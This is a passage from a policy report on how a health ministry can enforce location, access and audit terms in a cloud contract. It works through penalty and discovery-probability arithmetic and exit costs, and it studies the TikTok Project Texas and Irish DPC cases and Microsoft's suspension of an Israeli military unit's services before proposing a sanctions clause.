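The ministry would struggle to impose a loss of €30 million, three-quarters of the contract's total price. Cloud contracts often cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees, here €10 million. Under that cap, the provider gains from cheating unless the chance of discovery is above 60%. Courts in many countries also reduce or refuse to enforce an agreed penalty that is out of proportion to the interest it protects.

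Better checking lowers the required loss. If 1% of administrator sessions break the rules and the auditor draws a random sample from a complete log, that loss falls quickly as the sample grows.

| Sessions the auditor checks | Chance of finding a breach | Loss needed to deter a €6 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | €27 million |
| 100 | 63% | €9.5 million |
| 300 | 95% | €6.3 million |

Checking 300 sessions instead of 25 adds about €14,000 to each audit, at 20 minutes a session and €150 an hour. The larger sample lets the ministry replace a penalty that a court might strike down with one only slightly larger than the provider's gain.

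Penalties work only for breaches that leave a record. If the provider hands over a patient's file under a secret foreign court order, the ministry has almost no chance of finding out. No realistic penalty makes up for that, so the ministry has to prevent such breaches instead.

Delay weakens a penalty too. For a company that earns 8% a year on its money, a €30 million fine payable in five years costs about €20 million today. The fine would have to be €44 million to have the same effect as €30 million paid immediately. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates many of the largest technology companies in the EU, had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million. A court has to confirm each fine before the company must pay.

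The formula also assumes that someone at the provider compares the two sums. An engineer who sends a crash report abroad to close a ticket is unlikely to do so. A penalty can reduce such mistakes only indirectly, by giving managers a reason to pay for training and better controls.

### From a repair deadline to a new provider

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators get more cooperation if they start with persuasion and visibly keep harsher measures in reserve. The ministry's options follow roughly that order.

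| Response | When it fits | Why the provider may not fear it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair deadline | A first fault that the provider reports promptly | Repair may cost less than the provider saved |
| Damages or a fine | A deliberate, concealed or repeated breach | Liability caps, and years of appeals |
| Suspension | Records are still exposed | Hospitals suffer first |
| Loss of a licence or certificate | The provider cannot or will not comply | Officials hesitate to harm its other customers |
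| Moving to another provider | The ministry no longer trusts the provider | Moving is slow and expensive |

Giving the provider a deadline to fix the problem suits most faults. If a new feature has been writing prompts to a log abroad, the ministry first wants the provider to switch the feature off, delete the copies and show that it has done both. In the EU, the ministry itself must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, and must tell patients if the risk to them is high.

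The next responses are financial. The ministry can claim damages under the contract, and the authority can fine the provider up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for an unlawful transfer abroad. The ministry's quickest financial sanction is to withhold payment. If it pays €2.5 million each quarter, it can keep part of the next instalment until the auditors confirm that the provider has fixed the breach, and the provider has to sue to get the money before then.

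The ministry can suspend the service on its own by blocking the provider's address at the ministry's firewall. This immediately protects new prompts, but not records the provider already holds. Suspending individual uses is less disruptive. For example, hospitals could stop uploading whole records but keep using the model for letters that contain no names.

Only the body that granted a licence or certificate can revoke it. Withdrawing a certificate affects every customer that relies on it, including some whose data was never at risk. The same problem weakens the last resort under DORA, which is to order banks to stop using a provider.

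### When the customer cannot leave

A threat to leave works only if leaving would cost the ministry less than staying. Suppose the ministry discovers a breach halfway through a four-year contract and values the continuing harm at €3 million a year, or €6 million if it stays. Moving would cost €4 million in new software and testing, and hospitals would lose €5 million in staff time during six months without the service. Because leaving would cost €9 million, the ministry will stay, and a provider that can estimate these costs will ignore the threat.

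If a standby service lets the hospitals switch to the ministry's own machines and lose only €1 million in staff time, leaving costs €5 million and becomes the cheaper choice. The standby's chips cost about €1.6 million, but they could pay for themselves by making the ministry's threat to leave believable, even if it never has to leave.

Losing the ministry might also cost the provider less than the contract price. Two years of fees come to €20 million, but at an assumed profit margin of 25% the provider would lose only €5 million in profit. By the halfway point it would have saved about €3 million by cheating, so termination would deter it if discovery were certain. With a 20% chance of discovery, the average loss falls to €1 million, and termination would not deter it unless other customers left as well.

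The EU's Data Act removes some obstacles to switching cloud providers by capping a customer's notice period at two months and banning switching charges from January 2027. Doctors would still need retraining, and a new model would still need testing on the ministry's patients. Those tasks would account for much of the delay.

### Project Texas

TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance, is the longest test of location, access and audit conditions on one company. TikTok is not a cloud provider, but governments wanted much the same from it as the ministry wants: data stored in a named place, no uncontrolled access by the foreign parent's staff, and a right for outsiders to inspect.

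In the United States, the conditions came out of talks with the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. In August 2022, TikTok submitted a draft agreement of about 90 pages. Oracle, an American cloud company, would host US users' data, and a separate American subsidiary of TikTok would control access to it. Oracle would also inspect the source code and build the app from the inspected code. The government could shut TikTok down in the United States if the company broke certain terms. TikTok called the programme Project Texas and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it.

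TikTok put much of the plan into practice without waiting for approval. In June 2022, it announced that all new US traffic was going to Oracle's cloud. The same day, BuzzFeed News reported that leaked recordings from more than 80 internal meetings indicated that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed US users' data between September 2021 and January 2022. "Everything is seen in China," one employee said. A TikTok executive had told the Senate in October 2021 that a US-based security team decided who got access.

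TikTok could fairly reply that the recordings predated the move to Oracle, and that many of the meetings were about closing off this access. That reply is harder to make to later reports. In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained journalists' data, including their IP addresses, while trying to find out who was leaking to them. It dismissed four employees, two of them in China. Two months earlier, Forbes had reported a plan to track individual Americans, and ByteDance had disputed the story.

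In January 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that managers sometimes told staff of the American subsidiary to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels. It also reported that engineers in China changed the recommendation algorithm so often that the staff checking it could not keep up. TikTok disputed reports that the separation was ineffective, and the Journal relied partly on unnamed employees. But informal sharing is a plausible failure, because a person allowed to read a file can email it to a colleague.

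### Why the US government refused the plan

According to TikTok, the government stopped substantive negotiations on the draft agreement after August 2022, and in March 2023 it demanded that ByteDance sell the app. Congress wrote the demand into law in April 2024. The Justice Department said in court that officials did not trust ByteDance to keep the agreement and lacked the means to detect a breach. It said that the code had 2 billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years.

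That pace would be about 1.8 million lines a day, so software would have to do nearly all the reading. ByteDance would also keep changing the code during those three years.

The deterrence formula explains why the power to shut TikTok down did not satisfy officials. A US shutdown would have been an enormous loss for the company, but the government thought it was too unlikely to discover a hidden breach for the threat to work.

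TikTok said that Chinese authorities had never asked it for US users' data and that it would refuse if they did. Global investors owned more than half of ByteDance, and the government had produced no public evidence that China had obtained data through the company or manipulated what Americans saw. TikTok also complained that officials never explained what was wrong with its draft. The courts accepted that the government could act on a risk before it had proof of harm, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

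The government then hesitated to use its strongest sanction. TikTok went offline for less than a day that January, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement over the following year. A ban would have been unpopular because the app had so many American users. Still, the threat eventually led ByteDance to give up majority ownership of the part of the business that controls US data, which years of negotiation over Project Texas had not achieved.

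### The joint venture of 2026

In January 2026, TikTok announced the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Fortune (2025), citing an internal memo, reported that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold another 30.1%. Four of the terms correspond to the ministry's clauses.

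| Subject | Term | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Oracle's US cloud holds US users' data | What leaves the country so that Americans can use a "global" TikTok |
| Algorithm | The joint venture retrains, tests and updates it on US data, in Oracle's cloud | Who owns the underlying design |
| Code | The joint venture reviews it continuously, with Oracle's help | Whether reviewers can keep pace with changes |
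| Audit | Outside experts certify the security programme; Oracle checks compliance with the "National Security Terms" | Who checks Oracle |

Retraining replaces what the algorithm has learned from users elsewhere, but it does not by itself remove a preference that a programmer has written into the code, such as a rule that lowers the ranking of videos on one subject. Reviewers would have to find that rule in the source code. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) noted that it was still not fully clear who owned the algorithm. If ByteDance owns it and licenses it to the joint venture, new versions of the design could keep coming from China.

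Oracle hosts the data, owns 15% of the company, has an executive on the seven-member board and, according to the memo Axios obtained, audits compliance with the security terms. If it reported a serious breach, it would damage its own investment and accuse its own customer. But Oracle also has a reputation and large government contracts to protect, which gives it some reason to be strict. The ministry avoids this conflict of interest by choosing its own auditor.

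Fortune (2026) observed that the result looks much like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Oracle's hosting and code review do carry over from Project Texas. The larger change is in control of the operator, whose majority-American board now appoints the managers who decide whether to report a problem, although TikTok's chief executive sits on that board. Other TikTok companies still run advertising and online shopping in the United States. The press release lists no penalty for breaking the security terms.

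### Remote access from China to European data

TikTok's European programme, Project Clover, began in 2023 with a budget of €12 billion over ten years. TikTok leased data centres in Ireland and Norway and hired NCC Group, a British security company, to monitor data flows and check access controls.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), the Irish inquiry started in September 2021, after TikTok told the regulator that staff in China could open data stored elsewhere. TikTok kept the data in the United States and Singapore at the time. On 2 May 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced fines of €530 million and gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers.

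In its decision, the regulator treated remote access as a transfer of data to China, even though the files stayed on servers in other countries. TikTok had also described this access as a transfer, so the dispute was about whether the data had enough protection. EU law allows such transfers only if the data receives protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. TikTok relied on standard contract terms and security measures, and argued that Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand data that was not stored in China. The regulator replied that when an employee in China opens a file, a computer in China processes the data.

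In its own assessment of Chinese law, TikTok had identified counter-espionage, anti-terrorism and other laws that fell short of EU standards. According to the Data Protection Commission's summary of its decision (2025), the company broke the law because it failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" adequate protection. That breach accounted for €485 million of the fine. The other €45 million was for a privacy policy that, until December 2022, did not tell users that staff in China could see their data.

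The law required the company to prove that the data was safe, so the regulator did not need to find that Chinese authorities had read anyone's data, and it made no such finding. This avoided the problem with Project Texas, which failed because officials doubted they could ever detect a leak. The ministry can do the same by making the provider liable if it cannot show that it has complied with a term.

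### The data stored in China

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok said that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025, less than a month before the regulator announced its decision, TikTok reported that this was wrong. It had discovered in February that a limited amount of the data had been on Chinese servers, and said it had since deleted that data.

TikTok said it found the problem through monitoring set up under Project Clover. If so, the company used the programme to find something that investigators had missed for more than three years, and reported it even though doing so would clearly hurt its case. But the regulator had relied on TikTok's statement all that time, and the company waited about two months after the discovery to correct it.

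The regulator opened a second inquiry on 4 July 2025. This one included an inspection at TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The ministry should send inspectors earlier, before it has caught the provider in a false statement.

### Five years without a payment

TikTok appealed against the first decision. The Irish Times' *DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told* (2025) reported that the company told the High Court in Dublin that suspending the transfers would cost it $3 billion. A company asking a court to pause an order has good reason to give a high figure. But if the estimate is even roughly right, continuing the transfers was worth about five times as much to TikTok as the fine. In that case the fine alone could not have deterred it, even if discovery had been certain, and the suspension order was the more important sanction.

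The courts dealt with that order in stages:

1. In November 2025, the High Court paused it during the appeal. Without the pause, TikTok would have had to cut off thousands of employees in China by late March 2026, according to PPC Land. The court required TikTok to tell its users about the regulator's decision in plain language, Irish Legal News' *High Court* reported.
2. On 30 April 2026, the Supreme Court let the pause continue. The High Court had considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the possible damage to TikTok almost impossible to quantify, according to RTÉ. The Supreme Court also set a stricter test for future cases, in which a company must show a "strong case" that is likely to succeed at trial (Matheson's *Raising the bar* describes the change).
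3. On 3 June, the High Court upheld both findings of infringement but cancelled the corrective orders and sent them back to the regulator.
4. On 29 July, the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's highest court, as the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert records. The Irish court will use the answers when it decides the appeal against the fine (Newman (2026), in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*).

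TikTok did not dispute that staff in China had remote access, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). It argued that a company need only satisfy itself that the data is adequately protected. The judge, Rory Mulcahy, rejected this as unworkable. A regulator may examine the company's assessment, and a gap in it is enough to establish a breach, even if the regulator has not done its own study of Chinese law.

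TikTok won on two other points. Mulcahy found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law. The regulator had also failed to explain its conclusion that Project Clover's privacy measures, such as replacing users' names with codes before staff see the data, did not justify a milder order. These errors did not affect the findings of infringement, but they might have affected the remedy.

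TikTok's data transfers to China can therefore continue while the regulator reconsiders its ban (Stanciuc, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, 2026). The regulator said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue new sanctions (The News International, *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review*, 2026). More than five years after the inquiry began, TikTok has not had to pay the fine or cut off data access for its staff in China.

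The case has still cost the company something. *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (Irish Times, 2026) reported that the Irish company had set aside more than €900 million for legal matters, although this may cover other cases. The decision also gave TikTok a reason to strengthen Project Clover while the appeal continued. But a sanction that takes five years is too late for a ministry with a four-year contract, because the provider has already left.

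### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft enforced a condition much faster in 2025, when the customer was the one that broke it. On 6 August, The Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Much of the archive was in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

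Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and Microsoft did not open the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had drawn on sources that Microsoft could not consult because of its privacy commitments to customers. An earlier review, which Microsoft published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but the company admitted that it could see little of how customers use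 its software on their own systems.

Enforcement is still possible when a provider cannot read its customers' data. The provider will often learn of misuse from somebody else, but it can act on business records once it knows where to look.

The suspension may have done little to stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Copying that much data over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about a week. A customer that can leave that quickly has little to fear from suspension. The ministry would need months to move, so it would be in serious trouble if its provider accused it of breaking a term. The ministry's contract should therefore require notice and a hearing before the provider suspends the service,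 except to stop an attack in progress.

### Who found the breaches

Formal checks played a small part in bringing these cases to light.

| What came to light | Who revealed it | What formal checks had found by then |
|---|---|---|
| Access from China to US users' data | Someone who leaked recordings to BuzzFeed News | Nothing public, after more than two years of government review |
| Tracking of journalists | Forbes, then ByteDance's own investigation | Nothing public |
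| Remote access from China to European data | TikTok, in its dealings with the regulator | The inquiry had not begun |
| European data stored in China | TikTok, which credited its own monitoring | Nothing, in more than three years of inquiry |
| The Israeli surveillance archive | Sources who spoke to The Guardian and its partners | Microsoft's May review had found no evidence of harm |

Reporters also exposed Microsoft's digital escorts and Shenzhen University's rental of restricted chips. The press's role is probably smaller than these cases suggest, because auditors usually report to their clients in confidence and a fault they catch early never becomes a scandal. Still, most of these discoveries depended on insiders, either employees who talked or a company that reported itself.

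The ministry can encourage both the provider and its staff to report breaches. EU law already protects workers who report breaches of data protection rules, and the contract can extend that protection to any breach of its terms and to staff outside the EU. The provider itself needs confessing to cost less than staying silent. If the penalty for a concealed breach is €15 million and the chance of discovery is 50%, staying silent costs €7.5 million on average. A provider that saved €6 million through the breach would then do slightly better to confess if it had to repay the savings plus €1 million, a total of €7 million. If the chance of discovery is only 20%, staying silent costs €3 million on average and the provider does better not to confess, so an amnesty also depends on good audits.

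### The ministry's sanctions clause

This clause uses the ministry's earlier definitions and the repair deadlines in its audit clause.

1. **Proof.** The provider shall be able to show at any time that it is keeping the location, access and model clauses. If it cannot produce a record that the contract requires, the ministry may treat this as a breach.
2. **First steps.** On discovering a breach, the provider shall stop it, preserve all records and tell the ministry within 24 hours.
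3. **Payment.** For a deliberate or concealed breach, the provider owes €15 million, regardless of any limit on liability elsewhere. For any other breach, it pays for the ministry's losses.
4. **Voluntary reports.** If the provider reports a deliberate breach before anyone else discovers it, it owes only the money it saved plus €1 million.
5. **Guarantee.** A bank shall guarantee the €15 million and pay within ten working days of the ministry's written demand. The provider may go to court afterwards to recover the money.
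6. **Suspension by the ministry.** The ministry may stop using all or part of the service at once. It owes no fees for that part, and the provider shall keep the ministry's data intact and available for export.
7. **Suspension by the provider.** The provider shall give 30 days' notice and hear the ministry's reply before it suspends the service for a breach by the ministry. It may act sooner only to stop an attack in progress.
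8. **Leaving.** After one concealed breach, or two other serious breaches in 12 months, the ministry may end the contract. The provider shall continue the service at the existing price for up to 12 months while the ministry moves.
9. **Staff.** Nobody may punish an employee or contractor for reporting a suspected breach to the ministry or the health-data regulator. No confidentiality agreement prevents such a report.

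The €15 million penalty assumes that the ministry's checks have at least a 50% chance of discovering a €6 million breach. At 50%, deterring the breach would require a loss above €12 million. The ministry should record this calculation in the contract, because a court is more likely to enforce a penalty if it can see how the parties arrived at the figure.

The guarantee is meant to avoid the Irish problem, in which the company keeps the money throughout the appeal. If a bank charged 1% a year, the guarantee would cost €150,000 annually, which the provider would probably add to its price. Providers will object that the ministry could demand €15 million over a misunderstanding. A fair compromise would be for both sides to name an independent expert before signing, who would decide within 30 days whether the bank should pay.
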